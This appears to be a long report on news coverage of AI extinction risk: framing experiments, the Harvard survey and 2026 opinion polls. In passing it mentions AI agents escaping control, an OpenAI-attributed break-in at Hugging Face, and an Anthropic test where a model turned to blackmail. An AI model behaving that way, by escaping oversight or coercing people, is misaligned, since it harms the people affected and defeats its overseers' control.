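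Sponsored hosts don't necessarily agree with their sponsors either. Hank Green, the host of SciShow, told the newspaper that he leaned towards thinking the idea that AI would kill everyone was "silly".

Like editors, creators choose titles to attract an audience. Drew Spartz made a video about Anthropic's blackmail test that did poorly at first. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", using a detail from Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. The increase looks large beside the tiny effects of single words at Upworthy, but nobody tested the two titles on similar viewers at the same time, and YouTube's software may have begun recommending the video for other reasons.

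Whether such funding changes the natural course of a wave depends partly on what counts as natural, since company press offices have been supplying material for AI news for years. In 2026, political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump were also spending money, and called the safety campaigners "doomers". David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's low opinion of AI.

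The best theoretical guide is a computer simulation by the communication researcher Annie Waldherr. In her model, journalists who adapt to one another's coverage produce waves of news even without organised sources. When she added such sources, the waves became more frequent, longer and more volatile. If AI coverage works in the same way, campaign money could prolong a wave, or bring on the next one sooner, without having caused the public's interest. Waldherr modelled journalists but not audiences, so her results don't bear on whether viewers of a sponsored video look for more.

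The order of events also suggests that the campaigners were responding to public opinion as much as shaping it. For about a decade, donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading elite institutions. The turn to popular video came as discontent with AI companies was growing, which the campaigners saw as an opportunity.

They may also be promoting a subject that people find hard to act on. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, who repeatedly saw four at a time and picked the most and least persuasive. Messages about jobs and children ranked highest, and those about existential risk ranked last of six themes. This method only compares messages with each other, so even the lowest-ranked might persuade some people.

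Paid material makes public attention harder to measure. View counts for sponsored videos could hold up as long as sponsors kept paying, even if public interest fell. Searches are a somewhat better measure because people have to decide to search.

### Panics and warnings that proved right

People who compare alarm about AI with alarm about comic books can point to many other alarms that were out of proportion to the harm, such as the fear that magnetic fields from power lines cause cancer. Discover's *Annals of Amplification in Journalism* reports that researchers in many countries have carried out more than a hundred studies over three decades without establishing a link.

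Other alarms were about real dangers. In 1973 a study linked childhood radiation treatment to thyroid cancer and other diseases. A few months later a worker at Michael Reese Hospital in Chicago found a register of 5,266 former patients who had received such treatment, and the hospital set out to contact them. Bavli and Shvarts (2019), in *Michael Reese Hospital and the Campaign to Warn the US Public*, found that media coverage had a snowball effect. More hospitals followed, and then the National Cancer Institute began a nationwide campaign. News led to action that led to more news, much as on the Portuguese beach.

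A real danger can also lose the public's attention. *Setting The Agenda On Global Warming*, from the US National Association of Science Writers, describes a study of news coverage of global warming and public responses to it between 1981 and 1992. Taken together, the study's seven measures roughly followed a bell curve over time, peaking in 1989–90 and then declining.

The sociologist Allan Mazur found that ozone loss, rainforest destruction and species extinction were also prominent in American news from 1987 to 1990. Experts had already known about these hazards for years. Coverage fell after 1990 and did not recover between 1992 and 1996, although global warming and other problems grew worse in those years. Anyone judging by the amount of coverage in 1995 might have dismissed global warming as a passing panic.

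Ozone loss also complicates the record of past alarms. Governments agreed in 1987 to limit the chemicals responsible and later phased most of them out, which prevented the worst of the damage. When people act on a warning and prevent the harm, the warning can look exaggerated afterwards, so a list of alarms that "came to nothing" may include some of these cases.

The shape of an attention curve is poor evidence about a danger. Attention often rises sharply and then declines for both real and imaginary dangers, because journalists imitate one another and audiences tire. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and neither the spike of May 2023 nor the decline after it should change anyone's estimate of the risk by much.

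The source of a warning may help predict whether it proves true. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* describes a book in which Mazur examined 31 controversies from 1948 to 1971, long enough ago that many have since been settled. Warnings that reached the press from scientists working conventionally at orthodox institutions proved true more than twice as often as those from officials or citizen campaigners. The sample is small, and AI developers' staff don't fit these categories well because many are scientists whose employers sell the product in question.

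It would be more direct to compare attention with the harm itself. *Dynamic processes in risk perception* did this for nine social problems by comparing public concern with objective measures of severity. With AI, there is more to measure in 2026 than there was in 2014, when Musk and Hawking had only arguments to support their warnings. The Hugging Face break-in left records that the victim and outside investigators could examine, whereas the supposed effects of radio on children were spread thinly over millions of homes.

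A count of incidents in the news would still be a misleading measure of how often agents escape. After July, reporters had a reason to cover minor escapes they would once have ignored, and developers had a reason to look harder for them and disclose more. Reports could therefore multiply even if the rate of escapes stayed the same. Measuring that rate would require recording incidents by a fixed rule, whether or not they made the news, and dividing the total by the amount of work the agents had done.

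Waiting for such a record can also make a technology harder to control. Orben cites the philosopher David Collingridge, who argued that by the time a technology's harms are obvious, society usually depends on it so heavily that controlling it is slow, difficult and expensive.

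## Experiments: what risk stories do to readers' beliefs

In an experiment, researchers randomly assign some people to read a frightening story about AI and others not to. The groups should then be alike on average in everything else, including how worried they already were. If one group ends up more worried, the story is the likely cause. Counts of headlines, clicks and searches can't establish cause in this way. But participants in an experiment read what the researchers give them, usually once and often for pay, and answer questions about it soon afterwards.

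### Whether talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms

Bender and Hanna say that extinction warnings draw attention away from present harms, and the journal Nature made the same argument in a 2023 editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, call this the distraction hypothesis. They tested one version of it. If thoughts of extinction push other worries aside, people who have just read about extinction should rate immediate harms lower than people who haven't.

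The researchers ran three online studies between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. One group saw five headlines about existential risk, each with opening lines. Other groups saw five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times, so that only the content would differ between groups.

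The extinction headlines led readers to rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. A rise of 0.25 is equivalent to one reader in four moving up one point while the rest stay the same. The third study also found a rise of 0.31 on a ten-point scale, but this was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four of those would be expected to appear significant even if the headlines had no effect.

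"Capability" is an awkward measure of belief because a person can think AI capable of causing a catastrophe without expecting one. The question combined the two by asking "how likely you think it is AI will cause or be capable of causing" a problem. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the first study and added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter. The article gives no estimate of how much the headlines changed how likely people thought a catastrophe was, which is the measure closest to what opinion polls ask.

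For immediate harms, it gives the following differences between people who read extinction headlines and people who read none:

| Rating of immediate harms | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (five-point scale) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Capability (ten-point scale) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood (ten-point scale) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (ten-point scale) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

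Six of the seven differences are in the opposite direction from what the distraction hypothesis predicts, although only the rise of 0.18 was statistically significant after correction. The exception, a fall of 0.42 in the second study, narrowly missed significance and would be fair evidence of distraction on its own. But the larger third study repeated the question and found a slight rise. Its published p-value implies a plausible range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which is consistent with a small distraction effect but not with one as large as 0.42.

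Regardless of which headlines they had seen, people in the third study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally.

These results count against the idea that a reader has a fixed supply of worry. But a rating scale lets people report concern about every risk at once, while much of the criticism is about newspaper front pages, legislative calendars and research budgets, which have limited room. Discussion of extinction could crowd facial recognition out of a Senate hearing even if every voter still cared about both, and no survey of individuals would detect it. Asking people to rank the risks would at least force a choice. The first two studies included a ranking, but Hoes and Gilardi based their conclusion on the ratings.

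### Whole articles, single sentences and film images

Other experiments have found larger and smaller effects, depending partly on how much text people read. In May 2024 Palm and colleagues gave Americans a mock news article of about 400 words. One version described how AI would improve health care, work, public safety and education, and the other described how it would damage them. A control group read only a definition of AI. On seven-point scales, the negative article lowered expectations of AI's effects by 0.80 points and support for developing it by 0.67. The positive article raised expectations by 0.40 points and support by 0.24.

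This looks like what Rozin and Royzman called negative potency, since the bad news moved people at least twice as far as the good news. But the two articles may not have been equally strong. It is hard to say whether gaining personal tutoring is as good as losing writing skills is bad. Palm and colleagues also dropped people who spent less than 30 seconds on the article. The control group had no article, so this removed impatient readers only from the groups that were given one.

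*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) tested how reading about AI's energy use affects Americans' beliefs. On a scale from −100 to 100, a negative text lowered readers' view of AI's effect on the environment by 29 points, and a positive text raised it by 21. The negative text also lowered expectations of AI's effect on humanity by about 11 points, while the positive text had no clear effect on them. Brodeur and colleagues noted that this difference might not be due to negativity bias. The negative text was about AI in general, whereas the positive one was mostly about saving energy in buildings, so readers had less reason to apply it to AI's other effects.

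None of those texts was about extinction, but *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested a single sentence that mentioned it. In March 2020, some American adults read that, according to "some", AI "could spell the end of humanity". Others read a hopeful sentence saying that AI could solve many of the world's problems, both sentences, or neither. On a scale from 0 to 4, average support for AI was 2.41 after the warning, 2.59 after the hopeful sentence and 2.50 after neither. Only the difference between the warning and the hopeful sentence was statistically significant, and at 0.17 standard deviations it was below the 0.2 that researchers conventionally call small.

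The experiment also tested pictures, which makes it unusually relevant to the news of 2026. Some participants saw a Terminator robot, the Skynet logo and the villain of an *Avengers* film. Others saw an Amazon speaker and the Apple Siri logo, or two friendly-looking robots, or no picture. The pictures made no clear difference by themselves, but they did when combined with the text. Support was highest (2.70) when people read the hopeful sentence beside the Amazon and Siri images, and lowest (2.22) when they read the warning beside the film villains.

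That gap is probably an overestimate. It is the difference between the highest and lowest of 16 combinations, each seen by about 120 people, and the extremes of any such set are partly due to chance. If the pattern is real, a mention of Skynet would have little effect in a sober report and more in one that was already alarming.

People can also find an article frightening without becoming much more afraid of its subject. In *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle (2026) showed 1,151 Germans mock newspaper reports about robots that work beside people in factories. Ratings of the positive and negative reports differed by 59% on a scale from reassuring to frightening, but views of the robots themselves differed far less. Compared with people who had read a positive report, those who had read a negative one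 rated the robots' benefits 2 percentage points lower, their overall value 3 points lower and their safety nearly 6 points lower. (The paper labels the last scale "perceived risks", but the averages make sense only if a higher score means safer.) Everyone read either a positive or a negative report, so the experiment can't show whether the negative reports alarmed people or the positive ones reassured them.

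### Human-like wording

The experts' disagreement over the word "rogue" in the Hugging Face headlines was about anthropomorphic language, which describes an AI system as having human traits such as wanting, thinking or deciding. Critics of such language assume that it changes what readers believe. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on 718 Americans. The participants read seven or eight pages of neutral explanation about either language models or recommendation systems (the software that suggests films and products).

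Half of the participants read a version with human-like wording. In one passage about language models, the wording was that nobody fully understands "how they think"; in the plainer version, it was "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, they answered questions about who is to blame when AI does harm, whether people will lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, whether safety testing works and whether AI is good for society.

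Failing to find a difference is not the same as finding that there is none, so Hou and colleagues used a measure that can tell these apart:

Bayes factor = chance of the data if the wording has an effect ÷ chance of the data if it has none

This is the same kind of ratio as the one used to judge a warning. A factor of 5 means the data are five times as likely if there is an effect as if there is none, and a factor of 1/5 favours no effect just as strongly. By convention, factors up to 3 count as weak evidence, 3 to 10 as moderate, and above 10 as strong. The calculation requires an assumption about how large any effect would be, but other reasonable assumptions gave similar results.

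With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on whether AI would match human teachers. Hou and colleagues concluded that human-like wording makes little immediate difference, but said it might matter after long exposure.

This is good evidence about phrases such as "how they think" in a calm explanation, but weaker evidence about the headlines of 2025 and 2026. "Turns to blackmail" and "willing to kill to survive" liken software to a person and also attribute a crime and a motive to it. Replacing them with neutral wording would change the story's content as well as its style.

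The result may not hold for every belief either. In *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) had 862 Germans read a news-style article about AI. People trusted AI more when the article stressed progress instead of risk, and also when it used machine-like wording. In a second group, who talked to a chatbot instead of reading, human-like cues raised trust by giving people a sense of company. Silva Luna and colleagues called the effects "modest but systematic". Hou and colleagues did not measure trust, so both findings can be right.

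### A packet about catastrophe

Hou and colleagues gave another 97 people excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks from AI to test whether one reading session could change anyone's mind. One of the articles compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons.

These readers came to see AI's effect on society as worse, with a Bayes factor of 147,324. A Bayes factor measures the strength of evidence, not the size of an effect, but a figure this large from 97 people requires a substantial average change, probably at least half a standard deviation. Readers also lost confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor of about 37). Their views on blame and on the replacement of workers stayed about the same. The result for losing control of AI was inconclusive, which is surprising because they had read several pages about catastrophe.

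This analysis of the packet had no control group. Hou and colleagues compared each reader's answers before and after, so the change includes any effect of spending half an hour reading and answering questions about AI. The 718 people who received neutral packets could have served as the comparison.

The results on safety testing and losing control have a further problem, because the researchers, to avoid repetition, asked different questions before and after the reading. If the later questions invited gloomier answers, that would look like a change of mind. The question about society was the same both times, so that result is the most reliable of the three.

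Hou and colleagues also asked participants to describe a conversation between a person and a chatbot. After the catastrophe packet, people described the chatbot in more human-like terms. The researchers call the evidence for this "strong", but its Bayes factor was 2.67, which is weak by convention, and they call a factor of 2.89 weak in the same section. Someone who began with even odds should end up about 73% confident that the change was real. If it was, alarming stories might lead readers to talk about AI in the terms that critics dislike.

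### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a public talk at Harvard University in March 2026. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, audience members estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded.

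The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but the size of that increase is due in large part to the survey's format. People chose among seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the researchers counted each answer as the midpoint of its range. The median is the middle answer, so it jumped 20 points when that answer shifted from one range to the next. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who completed both surveys, 54 gave the same answer twice, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

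People who had heard only a little about the arguments changed their estimates most, raising them by 12 points on average, and none lowered theirs. Those who had heard a great deal raised theirs by 3 points. Among ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but ten people are too few to support any conclusion.

The rule for updating odds can help show whether the audience overreacted. A person who moved from 50.5% to 56.9% would be treating what they heard as about 1.3 times as likely if the danger is real than if it isn't, which is a cautious response to an hour of argument. For a newcomer who jumped from 50% to 70%, the ratio would be 2.3, which is harder to justify if the speaker would have given much the same talk in either case. But arguments can deserve more weight than this suggests, because a listener can check the reasoning without trusting the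 speaker.

The audience was also not typical, since they had chosen to spend an evening at a talk about a book with that title. Half of the roughly 180 people present did not complete both surveys. Before the talk, their median estimate was already ten times the 5% that AI researchers had given to a similar question in 2023. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study with one other person. The study had no comparison group, such as people attending a science talk on another subject.

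### Comparing the sizes

These studies used different scales, but dividing each change by the length of its scale allows a rough comparison.

| What people read or heard | What it changed | Change as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Negative text about AI's energy use, compared with no text | View of AI's effect on the environment | 15% |
| The same text | View of AI's effect on humanity | 5% |
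| Negative article of about 400 words, compared with a definition | Expected effects on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | 13% |
| Five extinction headlines, compared with none | AI's capability to cause catastrophe (five-point scale) | 6–7% |
| One-sentence warning of human extinction, compared with none | Support for AI | 2%, not statistically significant |
| Negative report on factory robots, compared with a positive one | Benefits, value and safety of the robots | 2–6% |
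| Harvard event, before and after | Mean probability of catastrophe | 6 points |

Beliefs changed most when the questions covered exactly what the text had just described. The article Palm and colleagues used discussed jobs, health care, public safety and education, and their questions covered the same topics. Broader attitudes changed less. It is easier to give someone an opinion on AI's electricity consumption, which few people had thought about, than to change their view of AI as a whole.

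On these figures, one more story about extinction changes a typical reader's beliefs slightly. The effect is far smaller than the mass terror some headlines described, but a shift of 6% of the scale across a whole country would be a large change in public opinion.

### Fear, sales and political action

If coverage mainly makes the companies' products seem more impressive, warnings should make AI seem more powerful at least as much as they make it seem more dangerous. Hoes and Gilardi's main finding, that readers came to think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, doesn't distinguish between these effects, because those readers may have become more afraid of AI, more impressed by it, or both. In their second study, they asked separately how powerful participants thought AI was. The responses might distinguish the two effects, but the article does not report them.

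Brodeur and colleagues asked about purchases. Their positive text made people more willing to pay for a chatbot subscription and to choose appliances with AI. The negative text did not make people more willing to subscribe, and it lowered their stated intention to use AI by 9 points on the 200-point scale. But the negative text was about electricity, so the experiment can't show whether a warning that a model is too powerful to control would attract customers.

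Changing a belief also differs from getting people to act on it. In the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, participants chose which messages would make them sign a petition or contact a representative, and existential risk came last of six themes. It was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, so people did not reject every message about large-scale danger.

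Trippenbach and colleagues attributed the result to three tendencies: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and respond poorly to dangers with no link to their own lives. The test did not examine any of these. It also used only three messages per theme, so one poorly worded message could lower a whole theme's average. The mental health theme, for example, averaged below zero, but its average rose to zero when a message about AI as a therapist was excluded.

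The low ranking is compatible with the effects Hoes and Gilardi found, because people can accept that extinction is possible and still prefer to sign a petition about jobs.

### From the experiment to the kitchen table

Participants in these studies had to read closely. Hou and colleagues tested their readers and excluded anyone who got more than two of nine questions wrong. If people at home opened Palm and colleagues' negative article at Upworthy's average rate of 1.39%, and it affected them as much as it did participants, the average shift among everyone who saw the headline would be about 0.01 points instead of 0.80. The headline might also affect people who don't open the article. Hoes and Gilardi's experiment used headlines and opening lines, which is closer to how most people see the news.

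People who choose to read alarming stories may also respond differently from people who have to read them. The Harvard audience suggests that those who seek out such stories are often already partly convinced.

The experiments could also understate the effects of risk stories. By 2024 almost everyone in a control group had already seen or heard some warning about AI, so the studies measured the effect of one more story, not of the first. The Harvard figures are consistent with this, since the people who knew least changed their beliefs the most.

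A demand effect occurs when participants guess what answer the researchers want and give it. The risk is greatest when people answer a question, read a frightening text and then answer again, as in the catastrophe packet and at Harvard. *Paper Summary*, a post about communicating extinction risk to the American and Dutch public, describes a study with the same design, in which everyone read or watched a warning, with no control group. Kestin and Soares acknowledged that their audience may have felt some social pressure, which anonymous answers would reduce but not remove.

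One remedy is to give the control group something to read. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes an experiment on AI experts in which three groups read warnings about technology and a fourth read a WIRED article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Another remedy is to record what people do, as in the first two studies by Hoes and Gilardi, which gave participants a petition for responsible AI development to sign. Signing a petition takes a little more commitment than marking an answer on a scale.

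The most serious gap is the lack of later surveys, without which nobody can tell how long a reader's new worry lasts. Hou and colleagues measured opinions within a single session, Kestin and Soares measured them at the event itself, and Bingaman and colleagues left the durability of their effects to future research.

If the effects of risk stories fade quickly, public worry would follow the volume of coverage, whereas lasting effects would leave the public more worried after each wave of stories. For example, suppose a story raises a reader's rating by 0.25 points and half of the remaining rise wears off each week. After two months, less than 1% of the rise is left. But a reader who sees a similar story every week will soon be about 0.5 points above the starting level just after each story, for as long as the stories continue.

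### Competing messages

News readers also see replies to the warnings, often in the same article. If negativity dominance holds, the warnings should outweigh the replies and leave readers more worried. The experiment by Bingaman and colleagues allows a simple check. The hopeful sentence raised support by 0.09 points and the warning lowered it by 0.09, so if the two effects simply add, people who read both should match the control group's average of 2.50. Negativity dominance predicts a lower average, but people who read both sentences averaged 2.55.

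The test showed no sign of dominance, but it was weak because neither sentence had a reliable effect on its own. Longer texts might produce a different result.

The research group AI Impacts presented about 570 people with arguments for AI risk, sometimes with counterarguments. According to PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, the arguments alone raised estimates of existential risk by an average of 1.3%. With counterarguments, more people lowered their estimates than raised them. The answer format (slider, buttons or text box) also affected people's estimates and how much they changed. These figures are tentative because PulseAugur's account is a machine-written summary, but they suggest that an article that includes counterarguments could leave readers less worried about AI than if they had read nothing.

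### Who gives the warning

If fear rises by the same amount whoever is speaking, that supports the view that coverage inflates it.

Brodeur and colleagues attributed their texts about energy to either a scientist or a news outlet, and the source made almost no difference. The negative text lowered people's view of AI's environmental effect by 28 points when attributed to a scientist and by 30 when attributed to a news outlet. The positive text raised it by 20 and 21 points, respectively. The only outcome the source clearly affected was how much people wanted a refrigerator with AI in it. Brodeur and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on home heating in which changing the messenger had no effect.

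This doesn't show that readers ignore sources. The news outlet in the experiment was reporting scientists' findings, so readers may have reasonably seen the same authority behind both versions. Neither source had anything to gain from the message, whereas an AI company warning about its own product does.

Zhang (2026), in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, describes an experiment that did include companies. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults saw a mock social media post about an AI risk, attributed to an AI company, scientists, the government, traditional media, a popular science commentator or an AI. They had to keep the post on the screen for 40 seconds. They also answered questions about the post's credibility, their fear of AI, and their trust in AI and in science. The published description gives the design and the data but no findings. The six sources and two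 kinds of risk made 12 versions of the post, each with only about 53 readers, so the experiment could miss all but large differences.

Scientists may not be neutral messengers on this subject either. In a national survey, researchers affiliated with the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that Americans view AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they doubt AI scientists' prudence. Someone who thinks AI scientists are reckless might discount their reassurances but believe their warnings.

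The content of a warning can also affect its credibility. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told Americans that AI would transform work by one of several dates. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that only the most distant forecast, for 2060, significantly raised worry about losing jobs, and that the researchers thought it might have seemed more believable than talk of imminent disruption. A significant result for one date but not the others doesn't prove that the dates had different effects. But if the researchers' explanation is right, the most alarming version of a warning, which is also the most likely to make a headline, may persuade fewer people than a milder one.

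## Opinion surveys: public worry before and after the warnings of 2026

In September 2026, AI developers and their staff issued several prominent warnings within about a week. American pollsters had asked some of the same questions about AI months or years earlier, so they could see whether the answers changed. Unlike participants in an experiment, the people they surveyed had either come across the news in daily life or missed it.

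### The warnings and who noticed them

The main events were:

- 21 July: OpenAI took responsibility for the break-in at Hugging Face.
- Early September: Jacob Coxon, a researcher, publicly resigned from Anthropic. As Landymore reported, he accused the company of "gambling with our lives" and claimed that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". Another Anthropic scientist, Evan Hubinger, echoed him.
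- 12 September: Anthropic's Dario Amodei published his essay asking the leading American AI companies to cooperate on slowing development. Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed the idea.

Most Americans heard some of this, judging by the 69% in the September Reuters/Ipsos poll who said they had followed the companies' calls for a slowdown. The figure probably overstates their attention, since someone who had only glanced at a headline could honestly say yes. The poll also asked about the calls for a slowdown, not about Coxon, so some of the 69% may never have heard of Coxon.

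This natural test has no control group, because everyone in the country lived through the same month. New data centres and the coming midterm elections also kept AI in the news that month. August is an imperfect baseline because newsrooms had already been covering the break-in for weeks.

### Questions that pollsters asked more than once

Measuring a change in opinion requires asking the same question more than once. In May, 71% of Americans told YouGov (2026) that AI development was moving too fast. In October, the Los Angeles Times reported a poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre, in which 64% thought so. It is more likely that the two pollsters reached different people or worded the question differently than that the warnings calmed people down.

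Publication dates can mislead as well. Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* announced in November that AI had entered Americans' ten greatest fears for the first time. But Chapman University had conducted the survey in April, months before the warnings. It was also the first of the university's 12 annual fear surveys to include questions specifically about AI, so the headline isn't evidence that fear had grown.

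Of the survey questions asked more than once, one from Reuters/Ipsos is closest to the warnings themselves. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports that 62% of voters in early October 2026 said AI could get out of control and put the future of humankind at risk. Roughly the same share had said so in August 2025. The break-in, the resignation and the essay all came between the two polls.

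The Quinnipiac University Poll's series is less directly about catastrophe. In September, 53% of Americans said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 34% expected more good than harm. Quinnipiac described this as "little changed" since March. Its March release had reported that a growing number of people saw more harm than good, so opinion on this question worsened before the warnings.

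Worry about jobs was also growing before September. Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 62% to 75%. The Pew Research Center asked a similar question in June, and TechSpot's *Pew survey* reports that 71% expected fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% two years earlier. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, by Pew researchers McClain and Park (2026), also reported rising concern among young adults.

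| Question | Earlier reading | Later reading |
|---|---|---|
| AI could get out of control and risk humankind's future (Reuters/Ipsos, voters) | About the same, August 2025 | 62%, October 2026 |
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, September 2026 |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | About the same, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 |
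| AI will reduce the number of US jobs within ten years (Gallup) | 73%, 2025 | 79%, 2026, before the September warnings |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years (Pew) | 64%, 2024 | 71%, June 2026 |

The two largest increases in the table are about jobs. Both came before the September warnings, so they can't be a response to Coxon or Amodei's essay, though earlier news about AI and work may have contributed.

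### Whether a three-point rise is real

The rise from 36% to 39% is the only change in the table that fits the timing of the September warnings. Reuters based *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) on this rise.

A change between two polls is less certain than either result alone, because both polls have sampling error. The September poll had 1,277 respondents. If the August poll was about the same size, the 95% margin of error for the change is:

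1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64 ÷ 1,277 + 0.39 × 0.61 ÷ 1,277) ≈ 0.038, or 3.8 points

The three-point rise is within that margin, so the true change could be anything from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 7. If opinion had not changed, two polls of this size would still differ by three points or more about one time in eight.

The real margin is probably a little wider than the simple formula gives, because pollsters weight their samples to match the population, which makes the results less precise. The Straits Times reports a margin of 3 points for the September poll, and the difference between two polls with that margin has a margin of about 4 points.

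The best estimate is still a small rise in worry, but these polls were too small to confirm it. Each would have needed about 2,000 respondents for a three-point difference to be statistically significant.

The "new high" in the headline was accurate, but Reuters/Ipsos had only been asking the question since March, so there were few earlier results to compare it with. If it had asked five times and opinion had never changed, the latest result would have had about a one in five chance of being the highest.

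The same caution applies to results that appear stable. Two polls of ordinary size can easily miss a change of three or four percentage points, so results described as "little changed" or "roughly the same" rule out a large rise in fear but not a modest one.

### Different trends on the left and right

Views can also diverge between groups while the overall totals stay stable. In 2023, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI might end humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, the figures were 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives.

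A 19-point rise among liberals is much too large to be sampling error. If liberals make up about a quarter of adults, it would raise the national figure by nearly 5 points on its own. But two readings three years apart can't show when the rise happened. If most of the rise came before August 2025, it would be consistent with the flat Reuters/Ipsos result.

News coverage alone doesn't explain why only liberals became more worried. In the articles that Allaham and colleagues studied, right-leaning outlets were more likely to describe unsafe AI in terms of mass harm or loss of control, yet conservatives' concern stayed level. Politics may be a better explanation. President Trump promotes AI and dismisses the warnings, which may have led liberals to associate the technology with him and reassured conservatives. This is a guess, and it can't be tested with YouGov's two readings.

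YouGov also reported a broader rise in concern in *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), about a survey from 18 to 21 September. The title conflicts with Quinnipiac's report of little change, but both could be right if people became more concerned about AI's risks in general without expecting more harm in their daily lives. In the YouGov survey, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious".

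That 24-point gap is much larger than the 10-point gap in the Politico poll, where 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. Asking about "very serious" risks identifies people with strong views, and the parties may differ more in how strongly people worry than in whether they worry at all.

### How wording changes the answer

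In 2026 polls, the share of Americans who worried about AI and human survival ranged from 17% to 73%, depending on what counted as worry.

| What respondents said | Share | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| They were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll, September |
| There was at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity | 63% | Politico, September |
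| AI could get out of control and risk humankind's future | 62% of voters | Reuters/Ipsos, October |
| They were very or somewhat concerned that "a technology" would end the human race | 41% | YouGov, March |
| There was a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% | ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, October |
| It was likely that AI would drive humanity extinct | 27% of voters | Jain, May–June |
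| AI would almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | Politico, September |

These answers don't necessarily contradict each other. A homeowner can be concerned about fire without thinking one is likely, because the loss would be so great. A question about concern therefore gets more agreement than a question about probability. The questions also differ in wording, since "threaten" is weaker than "end".

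The share of people counted as worried in the Politico poll depends on which answers a journalist includes. In the figures that Blaze Media published, 17% of respondents thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Including those who answered "moderate" produces the majority reported in headlines. Excluding them leaves 37%, which is close to the 33% who saw a "high risk" of extinction in the ABC poll.

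YouGov's question about a technology ending the human race drew concern from 41% of respondents, 32 points fewer than Quinnipiac's question about AI. This seems odd, because anyone worried that AI will end the human race should also worry that a technology will. YouGov's "will cause" is stronger than Quinnipiac's "could potentially threaten", which may account for much of the gap. Naming AI may also remind people of stories that "a technology" doesn't bring to mind. The six months between the surveys could matter too, though the repeated questions suggest that opinion changed too little in that time to explain such a large gap.

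The answer choices in a poll also affect its results. In September, 39% of Reuters/Ipsos respondents said AI was having a negative impact on society and 11% said it was having a positive one, while the other half were unsure or gave no answer. Almost everyone took a side in the ABC poll a month later, with 57% calling AI bad for society and 42% calling it good, according to The Pulse of NH.

Many unsure people will give an opinion when a poll leaves them little choice, which explains the 18-point difference in negative views between those two polls more plausibly than a sudden change within a month. If the two samples held similar views, those people leaned towards "good", since the positive share grew by 31 points and the negative share by 18. Fear was therefore probably not widespread among the undecided half of the Reuters/Ipsos sample.

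### Misuse worries people more than rogue machines

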